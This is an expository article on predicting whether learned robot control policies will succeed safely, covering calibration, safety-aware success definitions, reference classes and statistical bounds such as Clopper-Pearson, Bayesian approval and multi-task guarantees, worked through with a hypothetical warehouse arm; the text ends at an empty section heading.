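# Predicting whether a learned control policy will succeed before it runs

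## What is being predicted and why it bears on deployment

A control policy is the part of a machine that turns its observations into actions. In a robot arm, the policy takes in camera images and joint angles many times a second and outputs motor commands. In a software agent, it takes in text and outputs commands to other programs. Engineers wrote the older policies by hand, as rules and equations. To produce a learned control policy, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's actions match recorded demonstrations or earn a high score in practice runs. Anyone who plans to use such a policy wants to know how likely it is to do the job safely, preferably before it starts. Competency assessment means estimating that likelihood for a stated task, set of conditions and standard.

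The usual mathematical model of a control task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the machine, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A run is one attempt at the task, from the starting state until the task ends or time is up. Real robots fit the model loosely, since a camera gives the policy an observation of the state instead of the state itself. But the model correctly treats the next state as a matter of probability, which matters here because a frozen policy, one that has stopped learning, can start twice from what looks like the same position and succeed only once.

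In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026), a small arm had to put a green ball in a basket from ten fixed placements. Because of an operator error, one policy went through the same ten placements twice, ten minutes apart. It succeeded seven times out of ten each time, but the two sets of results agreed at only six placements, close to the 5.8 expected by chance. Ten pairs are too few to settle how much of a run's result is luck, but they suggest that a predictor should estimate the probability of success.

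A hypothetical warehouse arm has a policy that moves bins to a cart. Its developers test it 200 times, 160 in bright light and 40 in dim light. They count a run as a safe success if the bin reaches the cart and the arm breaks no safety limit on the way. The arm succeeds safely in 188 runs (94%). The rate is 98.1% in bright light (157 of 160) and 77.5% in dim light (31 of 40). In 2 of the 12 failures the arm breaks a safety limit, and in the other 10 it only fails to get the bin to the cart.

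### Why the limits of a learned policy are hard to guess

People are fairly good at judging one another's competence. Someone who watches a colleague steer a forklift down a tight aisle can guess what else that colleague can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has remarked that this habit of generalising fails for AI systems. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) takes up his remark and traces much of the trouble to design assumptions. Designers have limited time and computing power, so they build a system around assumptions about the job. The system will probably work as designed while those assumptions hold, but its odds of success often drop sharply when one fails. Nobody can list all the assumptions in a complicated system, let alone check them. Learned policies make this worse because they pick up many assumptions from their training data that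 nobody chose, such as the height of the camera or the time of day when someone happened to record the demonstrations.

The resulting limits can be odd. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a robot policy that succeeded in 96.75% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. With no further training, it succeeded in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions of those tasks. Its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting and 94.05% with changed background textures, but only 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with a different starting position for the robot. Some kinds of alteration were harsher than others, so this ranking may not hold in general. Still, a user who knew only the 96.75% could not have predicted which changes would cause the most failures.

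Intuition is no better at predicting the effect of lighting, the condition that matters in the warehouse. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often collect demonstrations under a narrow range of lighting and camera exposure, so a brighter or darker image can change the policy's actions even when no object has moved. Yet when Cowling cut the light in the room from about 520 lux to about 45, four policies succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, compared with 20 of 40 before. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which probably compensated for most of the change, since images from the front camera were only 3% darker. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of ten percentage points, and none of the policies received a very dark image. A gap like the warehouse arm's, 98% against 77.5%, is therefore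 plausible for one arm but might not appear on another whose camera adjusts its exposure automatically.

### The terms of an assessment

Israelsen and colleagues define competency assessment using five terms, which can be illustrated with the warehouse arm. The agent is the set of algorithms, models and data that picks the actions, here the frozen policy. The context is everything the agent works in, which here includes the arm and its camera, the onboard computer, the bins and the light. An outcome is any result that somebody cares about, such as whether the bin reached the cart, how long that took and whether the arm hit anything. The evaluator does the judging and could be a shift manager, a safety engineer, a monitoring program or the agent itself. The standard is the benchmark the evaluator applies, such as a minimum rate of safe success.

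Hardware is part of the context in this scheme, so if the warehouse buys a second arm with a cheaper camera and copies the policy onto it, the agent is the same but the assessment has to start again. Competence also depends on the standard. A manager who wants most of the bins moved may consider the arm competent, while a safety engineer who looks at 2 unsafe runs in 200 does not. Norton, Admoni and colleagues include a time limit in their version of the definition in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, since an arm that delivers the bin an hour late has also failed at the task.

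Israelsen and colleagues also separate perceived competency from actual competency. The arm's actual competency is its success rate in the conditions where it really operates. The 94% is someone's estimate of that rate, which can be inaccurate even when the arm performs well.

An evaluator can make the assessment before, during or after a run. Norton and colleagues illustrate this with a case similar to the warehouse one, in which a mobile robot gathers bolts and screws into a bin and takes it to a person building gearboxes. Before the job, the assessment is a forecast, and the person can still fetch the parts by hand. During the job, it can prompt a change of plan. After the job, it can only inform the next one. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves fewer choices, which is why people accept the weaker evidence available at the start.

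Even at the start, one can estimate two different probabilities. The average success rate is the probability of safe success over the mix of conditions in which the policy will work. The per-run estimate is the probability of safe success for a particular run, given what is known when it begins. If x stands for what is known and p(x) for the probability of safe success given x, the average is the mean of p(x) over the runs the arm will actually perform. For the warehouse arm, that is 0.8 × 98.1% + 0.2 × 77.5% = 94%. If the arm moves to a shift in which half the runs take place in dim light, the average falls to 87.8%, even though the policy is the same.

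Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a starker example. An agent succeeds at one task 20% of the time and at another 80% of the time, and the harder task makes up three quarters of the work. Its average success rate is 35%, which matches neither task. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, propose using prepositions to distinguish such claims. A system is proficient "at" a goal in one configuration and environment, and "within" a range of them. The arm's 94% is a "within" claim, but it is very easy to mistake for a claim about the next bin in particular.

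The estimated chance that a given run will succeed depends on what the evaluator knows. A manager who knows the light level can estimate the next run's chance of success at 98.1% or 77.5%, depending on the level. A manager who also knew the bin's weight might be able to refine those estimates further. Neither manager is wrong, although the run itself will either succeed or fail.

### The decisions that wait on the estimate

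Predictions of a policy's success inform three decisions. The first is release, which is whether to put the policy into use at all. It depends mostly on the average success rate over the expected conditions and on how often failures are unsafe. These figures may go into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second is dispatch, which is whether to send the arm or a person to each job, and it requires the per-run estimate. The third is how closely to watch the arm if it is sent.

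Israelsen and colleagues recruited 255 people online to supervise a simulated doughnut truck, which had to cross a road network before a motorcycle gang caught it. For each map, the supervisor approved or cancelled the delivery. Successful deliveries earned money, a cancellation cost a little, and an approved run that ended in capture cost a lot. Some supervisors received the truck's own reports on its likely outcome and on the quality of its route planning. Those who had both reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. However, unlike many learned policies, the truck's planner had an explicit model of its environment, the road network, and could simulate the trip many times before setting out.

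The user of a household robot often decides whether it should attempt a task. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to put a vase on a shelf. The owner can leave the robot unsupervised if its success rate is very high, but may stand by to catch the vase, teach the robot more or decide against using it if the rate is very low. In the paper's online study of 112 people, higher success rates made participants more comfortable with the robot, and participants wanted both records of real runs and an estimate for the new task. One participant found anything below 70% "iffy".

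Their guesses about single runs were less impressive. Only an estimated success rate improved these guesses, and with it people were right 61.9% of the time. The robots in the study succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would probably have been slightly more accurate. Some of this shortfall may come from the scoring, since the researchers inferred the guesses from a five-point confidence scale and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure.

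DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, addressed the same need with a programme, now complete, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA's announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), says that autonomous systems gave their operators no warning when a change in the weather or the light would alter the systems' performance. The programme's page, DARPA's *CAML*, says that learning systems could not communicate, among other things, their "likelihood to succeed under specific conditions". The agency wanted that information to plan missions, decide how much autonomy to grant a machine and adapt the machine's behaviour to the conditions. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the programme asked its research teams for ways to measure whether a competency report covers all the influences on performance, gets the effect of each one right and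 predicts the level of competency accurately, and whether the machine then keeps to that level.

In the announcement, the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, offered a simplified example. A passenger must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so in these conditions more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy and fewer than 100 attempts. On these numbers alone, the 99% car is clearly the better choice, although the example presents the choice as a dilemma. A car whose true accuracy was 90% would get 98 or more right out of 99 less than once in a thousand tries. It is harder to know whether the 99% car's earlier attempts took place in conditions like tonight's. The passenger would also want to know the probability of arriving unharmed, which depends on more than telling people from objects.

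### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the warehouse buys a program that outputs a probability of safe success before each run. The program is calibrated if its probabilities match how often runs succeed. For example, about 80% of the runs to which it gives an 80% probability should succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the runs that succeed than to the runs that fail.

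A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

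Here are three possible predictors for the warehouse arm, scored on its 200 test runs.

| Predictor | Output in bright light | Output in dim light | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 94% | 94% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0564 |
| Light-based | 98.1% | 77.5% | Yes | 0.79 | 0.0496 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 95% | No | 0.79 | 0.0560 |

The constant predictor outputs 94% for every run, and 94% of the runs succeeded, so it is perfectly calibrated on these runs. But because it gives successful and failed runs the same score, it can't tell them apart, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A manager who relies on it can only send the arm every time or never. The light-based predictor lets the manager give the dim runs to a person. On the test runs, that would have prevented 9 of the 12 failures and given up 31 runs in which the arm would have succeeded. Whether that is a good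 trade depends on how bad a failure is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain forecasts. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

The light-based predictor's AUROC is the fraction of success-failure pairs it scores in the right order, counting each tie as half. There are 188 × 12 = 2,256 such pairs. In 1,413 of them, the success happened in bright light and the failure in dim light, so the order is right. Another 750 are ties and 93 are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of (1,413 + 375) / 2,256, or 0.79.

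The Brier scores are almost alike, partly because failures are rare. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, gives the standard decomposition of the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the constant predictor's score, 0.0564. The light-based predictor has no miscalibration on these runs and a discrimination of 0.0068. The overconfident predictor has the same discrimination but a miscalibration of 0.0064, so it scores about the same as the constant predictor, which has no information about individual runs. AUROC alone would miss this difference because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) warns for that reason that the model with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to use.

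Miscalibration is often the easier fault to fix. Recalibration replaces each output with the success rate observed in past runs that received that output. For the overconfident predictor, 100% becomes 98.1% and 95% becomes 77.5%, which makes it identical to the light-based predictor. Recalibration doesn't improve the constant predictor, because it has only one output to correct.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that is close to the constant predictor. AI agents reviewed proposed software fixes and estimated the chance that each fix was correct. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but 35% of the fixes were correct. A simple recalibration, which fits an S-shaped curve from the estimates to the results, cut the average gap between estimate and frequency from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed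 at 0.58 because a rising curve cannot change the order of the estimates.

Some recalibration methods reduce accuracy. Resin re-examined histogram binning, which sorts a model's outputs into bins and replaces each output with the frequency observed in its bin. On 100-class image classifiers, one version removed more than 90% of the miscalibration but lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression, which requires only that a higher output never maps to a lower probability, removed about half of the miscalibration and kept accuracy at 77.0%. An earlier study, which judged the methods by calibration error alone, had ranked that version of binning first.

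## Stating the claim: task, conditions and safe success

Calibration and discrimination both compare predictions with outcomes, so both require a definition of success. "The arm is 94% reliable" does not specify the task, the conditions or the safety limits. A tester could check the claim that version 3 of the policy, with its standard settings and camera, succeeds in at least 90% of runs when 80% of the runs take place in bright light and 20% in dim light. A run would count as a success if the arm moves one bin from the shelf to the cart within 60 seconds of the start command, without dropping it or pressing on anything with more than 200 newtons of force. The warehouse could choose other figures, but it should choose them before testing starts, or it will be tempted to pick the ones that suit the results.

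Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, define a success rate only for a model m under conditions c. They write it as S(m, c), the average of Y, where Y is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

### The policy and its settings

"Version 3" has to cover more than the numbers inside the neural network. Many of the newest robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *vla-eval* (2026) presents a program for testing VLAs and reports problems its developers had when they tried to reproduce published scores. Using the wrong source for the robot's own position cut one policy's success rate from 97.8% to 42%. Confusing target positions with changes in position cut success to zero. Both are lists of seven numbers, so nobody could spot the mistake from the data alone.

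Another setting is how many actions the policy carries out before it takes a new observation. In Ide and colleagues' runs on ten LIBERO tasks, a VLA called π0.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time at its default of 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds, and 98.2% of the time at 10 actions. Stray text in the instructions can also matter. An altered version of LIBERO adds strings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to most of its instructions. Removing them raised a small VLA's success rate on one group of tasks from 7.3% to 59.0%, although the rates of eight of the ten models tested changed by at most 8.2 percentage points. If the warehouse's ordering software adds a bin number to each instruction, the test instructions should include one too.

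Further training produces a new policy, which needs a new assessment. After Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, it still succeeded every time from the standard starting positions, but its success rate with the object in other places fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

### The start and end of a run

In Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the arm has 30 seconds from the start of each run to get the green ball into the basket. A ball still in the gripper when time runs out is a failure. The 30 seconds include any time before the arm moves. This matters because one of the four policies never moved the arm in 47% of its runs, and timing each run from the first movement would have removed those failures from the record. For real robots, *WISE* (2026) adds that partial completion is a failure, nobody may step in after the start, and testers don't retry failed runs.

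The end of a run is easier to get wrong. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a run as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. The paper follows a convention from research on robots that learn by trial and error, but in a warehouse, a bin that reaches the cart and then falls off is a failure. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds the robot still and continues the simulation for five seconds after it reaches the goal, to catch an orange that rolls off its plate or a bottle that tips over.

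### Completed and completed safely

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes the usual success test as a function that takes a state of the world and an instruction and returns 1 or 0. The result doesn't depend on how the robot reached that state. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the robot must move a coffee can with a bottle standing on it. A policy that simply moves the can knocks the bottle to the floor and still passes.

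Across 97 such tasks, four policies completed 33.7% of their runs but only 9.8% safely. Luo and colleagues designed every task to have an unsafe shortcut, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still found a gap when it added safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop runs but broke a safety limit in 18–28% of all runs. In simulated kitchens, the policy with the highest completion rate finished 81.9% of its runs but only 44.2% safely.

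*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore sorts runs into four groups: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The warehouse arm has 188 safe successes, 10 safe failures and 2 unsafe runs. Its completion rate is between 94% and 95%, depending on whether the bin reached the cart in the 2 unsafe runs, so the runs that worry the safety engineer change the rate by at most one percentage point. Counting only violations would also mislead, because a policy that does almost nothing can look safe. Of Luo and colleagues' four policies, the one that left the fewest unsafe scenes also completed the fewest tasks. But failed runs are not generally safe. In Fan and colleagues' data, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

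Someone also has to set the safety limits. Fan and colleagues' main limits are 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should leave alone, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint. They based these on safety standards, hardware limits and similar references instead of fitting them to the policies' behaviour. Each limit applies only where it makes sense. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting it. Even so, in one kitchen task every successful run by every policy broke a limit. Either the task requires the contact that broke it or the policies all make the same avoidable mistake, and we can't tell which from the success rates. A yes-or-no limit also treats a push of 201 newtons like one of 500, so recording the size of each violation is useful.

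### Why reward is not a probability of success

Some policies trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, come with a value function. This function gives the expected total reward from a given state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to treat a high value as a high chance of success.

Value averages over good and bad outcomes, so policies with very different chances of success can have the same value. In one version of the doughnut-truck problem, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on arrival. Suppose a cautious route always gets the truck there in eight steps, while a direct route takes two steps and ends in arrival 70% of the time and capture 30% of the time. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the cautious route is worth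 1,000 − 800 = 200 points. The direct route is worth 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × (−1,200), which is also 200 points.

The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every reward doubles the value without changing what the policy does or how often it succeeds. Designers often adjust the rewards until the machine behaves acceptably, so the numbers mean little on their own.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend defining the desired outcome separately, for example that the truck arrives in time and escapes capture, and then simulating the policy many times to see how often that outcome occurs. Value equals the probability of safe success in the special case where the only reward is 1 point for a safe success and later rewards count in full. With a discount of 1% per step, a certain success 100 steps away would have a value of 0.37. A learned value function is also only an estimate, so someone would still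 have to check it against real runs.

### Operating conditions and their mix

Light is an obvious condition to include in the warehouse's claim, but conditions that nobody varied are easy to miss. In six of the ten LIBERO tasks that Ide and colleagues examined most closely, the object to pick up starts in the same place in all 50 standard tests, within 0.7 millimetres of where it was in the training demonstrations. Two policies each succeeded in about 98% of the standard tests. When the researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, one policy still succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other only 22.1%. They kept only the new positions where a third policy usually succeeded, so the task was possible there. The 98% figure was accurate for both policies, but only for a very narrow set of starting positions.

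The claim needs to include the share of runs expected under each condition as well as the conditions themselves. The warehouse arm's average success rate falls from 94% to 87.8% when runs in dim light increase from a fifth of the total to half. It meets the 90% standard only if dim runs are at most about 39% of the total, so the same frozen policy could pass on the day shift and fail on the night shift.

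The mix of bright and dim runs can also change which policy is better. A rival that succeeds safely in 93% of bright runs and 91% of dim ones would average 92.6% if a fifth of the runs were dim, which is below the first policy's average. If half were dim, it would average 92%, well above the first policy. A benchmark's overall score also depends on a mix, usually one that gives each task equal weight, and there is little reason to expect a warehouse's work to match it. A few weeks of light readings from the building would give a better estimate of its mix.

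### Choosing the reference class

A manager deciding about the next bin wants the success rate for similar runs, but a run can be grouped with others in many ways, and the groups have different success rates. This is the reference-class problem. Suppose the next bin is heavy and on the top shelf, and the light is dim. We might get these four estimates from the test record. The standard error is the typical gap between an observed rate and the true one.

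| Runs counted as similar | Test runs | Safe successes | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | 188 | 94% | 1.7 points |
| Dim light | 40 | 31 | 77.5% | 6.6 points |
| Dim light, heavy bin | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 17 points |
| Dim light, heavy bin, top shelf | 2 | 2 | 100% | too few runs to estimate |

Each row is more relevant to the next bin than the row above it but is based on fewer runs. The last row matches the situation exactly but has so few runs that it is almost useless. Israelsen and colleagues describe the same range in the statements people make about a machine, from the general claim that it can "carry heavy loads in hot humid weather" to one that specifies the route, load, speed and temperature.

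A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest group that still has enough runs, which here is probably the runs in dim light. The best conditions to split by are those that change the success rate most. For the policy in *RoboSeed*, camera position would be a far more useful split than lighting. The evaluator must be able to observe the condition before the run starts, and should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough ways to divide 200 runs, some group will have a perfect record by luck.

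### The limit set by chance

The arm fails 22.5% of the time in dim light. Most of those failures may involve heavy bins, in which case a manager who knew the weight could predict them. Or the arm may sometimes succeed and sometimes fail from exactly the same start, in which case no predictor that uses only the start can be right every time. Repeated runs from the same start would show whether this happens.

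*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy on 24 tasks in a simulated kitchen, with 30 fixed scenes per task. The policy ran 16 times in each scene, for 11,520 runs in all. Only the random seed, which determines the noise the policy uses to generate its actions, changed between runs of the same scene. With the first seed, the policy succeeded in 463 of the 720 scenes (64.3%). It succeeded at least once in 557 scenes (77.4%), including 94 where it had failed with the first seed, and failed all 16 times in the other 163.

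The effect of retrying differed between tasks. When turning off a tap, the policy succeeded on the first try in 21 of 30 scenes and at least once in all 30. When moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, it succeeded on the first try in 19 scenes and never in the other 11.

These results can also be used to estimate how well any predictor could do from the start alone. Averaged over all the seeds, 64.4% of single runs succeeded, and in 69.0% of pairs of runs from the same scene at least one did. Both runs therefore succeeded in 2 × 64.4 − 69.0 = 59.8% of pairs, and the two runs had different outcomes in about 9.2%. If a scene's true success rate is p, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). The best guess is the more likely outcome, which is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This error probability is at least half of 2p(1 − p) and at most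 all of it. So even a predictor given every scene's true success rate would get between 4.6% and 9.2% of these runs wrong.

Such a predictor would have a Brier score of about 0.046, compared with 0.229 for one that always predicted 64.4%. Around four fifths of the uncertainty about a run therefore came from differences between tasks and scenes, which were visible at the start.

Outcomes are probably less predictable on real robots, because friction, light and timing vary as well as the seed. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on ten placements, the two totals differed by 2 successes on average, compared with about 1.8 for two sets of ten coin tosses. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real arm attempted each scene three times. One policy tried to put bread on a plate in five scenes. It succeeded on all three attempts in one scene, on one attempt in each of two others, and on none in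 the remaining two.

Repeated runs from the same start show how much the outcome varies by chance, but they are an inefficient way to estimate the average success rate. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) splits the variance of a test score into differences between set-ups and chance within each set-up, and extra repeats reduce only the second part. If Yuan and colleagues' scenes were a random sample of the conditions of use, running 45 of them 16 times each would give an average with a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points. With the same number of runs, testing 720 different scenes once each would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

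## Measuring the average success rate from test runs

The warehouse arm succeeded safely in 188 of 200 test runs, or 94%, and its developers want to claim a true success rate of at least 90%. An arm with a true rate below 90% could score 94% by luck. The chance of this depends mostly on the number of runs.

### The binomial model and an exact bound

A failure here is any run that is not a safe success. If every run fails with the same probability p, and the result of one run has no effect on the others, the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail.

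The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, uses this formula in reverse. It is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ, a small number the tester chooses in advance. For 12 failures in 200 runs and δ = 5%, the bound is 9.5%. An arm with that failure rate would fail 12 or fewer times in about one in 20 such tests, and a worse arm would do so less often. The developers can therefore claim a safe success rate of at least 90.5% with 95% confidence. This is only just above 90%, and a thirteenth failure would have lowered it to 89.9%.

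The 95% describes the method rather than this particular arm. Over many tests, at least 95% of such bounds will be correct. A common shortcut, the observed rate minus 1.645 standard errors, gives 91.2% for the arm, which is slightly too high. If every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the shortcut gives a bound of 100% however few runs there were. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject such approximations for safety work and use the Clopper–Pearson bound. Their procedure is for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor and cannot inspect its internals.

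Smaller groups of runs support much weaker claims. The arm succeeded in 31 of 40 runs in dim light, so the developers can claim a success rate of only 64% there. It broke a safety limit in 1% of all runs, but the upper bound on that rate is 3.1%.

Many robotics papers run each task only ten times. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the 95% range for every possible result, using a similar method called the Wilson interval. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 72% to 100%, and five out of ten with 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs per task to draw conclusions about single tasks. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 100 runs narrow the range to about ten percentage points either side of the measured rate.

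### How many clean runs are enough

For a test without failures, the bound has a simple formula. A policy with failure rate p gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

Showing that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs without a failure, since ln(0.1) / ln(0.95) = 44.9. Showing the warehouse's claimed 90% success rate at 95% confidence would have taken only 29 such runs.

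Showing that failures are rarer takes far more runs. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 runs. At a minute each, they would take three weeks of continuous operation, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 runs. The time required is a major reason to run trials in simulation.

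GS and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% when some of the runs fail.

| Failures in the test | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy that is far better than the standard can prove it cheaply, while one that is only slightly better needs thousands of runs.

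GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. In 10,000 runs of a simulated driving task, one policy missed the goal in 1.64% and exceeded the budget in 3.00%. Either figure alone would have met the 5% standard. In total, 4.60% of runs failed, but the upper bound on the failure rate was 5.10%, so the policy was rejected.

That verdict also depended on the number of noise levels tested. GS and colleagues checked each policy under nine levels of noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine results at once, so they divided the allowed 10% chance of error by nine, a step known as the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. A buyer who cares only about operation without added noise doesn't need the correction.

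### The probability that a policy meets the standard

A manager would probably rather know how likely the arm is to meet the standard. Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate this probability, but someone must first choose a prior, which specifies how plausible each success rate was before the test.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, calculate the probability that a policy for landing a simulated aircraft meets a required success rate. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After S successes and F failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). The approval probability is the area under this distribution's curve above the required rate.

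Test results of 10 successes out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give a 100% success rate, but the second is much better evidence. If the required rate is 95%, the probability that the policy meets it is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%, after 10 out of 10, and 1 − 0.95^201, or more than 99.99%, after 200 out of 200. The warehouse arm has a 97% probability of meeting the 90% standard, but would have only a 21% probability of meeting a 95% standard.

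Jiang and Yang test each controller for 30 to 100 runs, stopping to approve it when the approval probability reaches 95% or to reject it when the probability falls to 5%. Of the 12 controllers they tested, the rule rejected nine within 32 runs, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time, slightly above the required 95%, but its approval probability was 57%. After 100 runs, a controller needs at least 99 successes for approval, since 98 give a probability of only 89%.

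With a uniform prior, the Bayesian answer is close to the Clopper–Pearson one: approval at the 95% standard takes 58 runs without a failure, compared with 59. But a uniform prior builds in an assumption that, before any runs, a policy has only a 5% chance of having a success rate above 95%. A developer whose last five versions all exceeded that rate could reasonably argue for a more favourable prior, and a safety engineer could reasonably refuse. Their answers would differ until there were enough runs to outweigh the prior.

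### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more runs than checking one against a fixed standard, because luck affects both scores. Under the usual formula for comparing two proportions, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the policies are equal. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the true gap of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of the 1.96 required for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 required for the 80% chance of detection.

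Halving the gap between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, to about 1,470 per policy for 60% against 65%. Comparing the warehouse's rival policy from the previous section, at 92.6%, with the one at 94% would require about 5,000 runs per policy. Few laboratories run nearly that many tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an example with 20 runs per policy, where a gap of 18 points still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is better.

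Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which it took 80 yes-or-no trials to establish a difference between two policies, but 18 with a continuous score. Partial scores are good for choosing between two policies, but they can't support a claim about safe success, since an arm that regularly carries the bin most of the way to the cart would score well without completing the task.

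### Sampling tasks as well as runs

The arm's 200 runs all took place in one warehouse. If the company wants to install it in others, each will in effect be a new task, with its own shelves, floor and lighting. More runs in the first warehouse would improve the estimate of the arm's success rate there, but would give almost no information about how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, treat the tasks as a random sample. To apply their method, the company would pick n warehouses at random from those where it might install the arm and run the policy many times in each. For each warehouse, it would calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate, with only a small probability β that the bound is wrong, then count how many bounds fall below the required rate.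 A theorem turns this count into a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy meets the required rate in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all such warehouses. Theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Probably" refers to the confidence, and "approximately" to the fraction ε of warehouses where the policy may fall short.

If the company knew each warehouse's true success rate, the zero-failure rule would apply to warehouses instead of runs. If all 20 warehouses were good, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of all warehouses are good. In practice the company has only estimates, and some of the lower bounds may be wrong. The theorem allows for a few such errors, which weakens the guarantee. With 200 tasks, δ = 1% and β = 1 in 10,000, the guarantee from a perfect result covers about 93% of new tasks, compared with 97.7% if the true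 rates were known.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and navigation tasks and compared its guarantees with success rates from 10 million runs per environment. The guarantees held in every case and were fairly tight. They apply only to new tasks from the same source as the tested ones, so a guarantee based on a sample of modern warehouses doesn't cover a cold store.

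### Where the assumptions break

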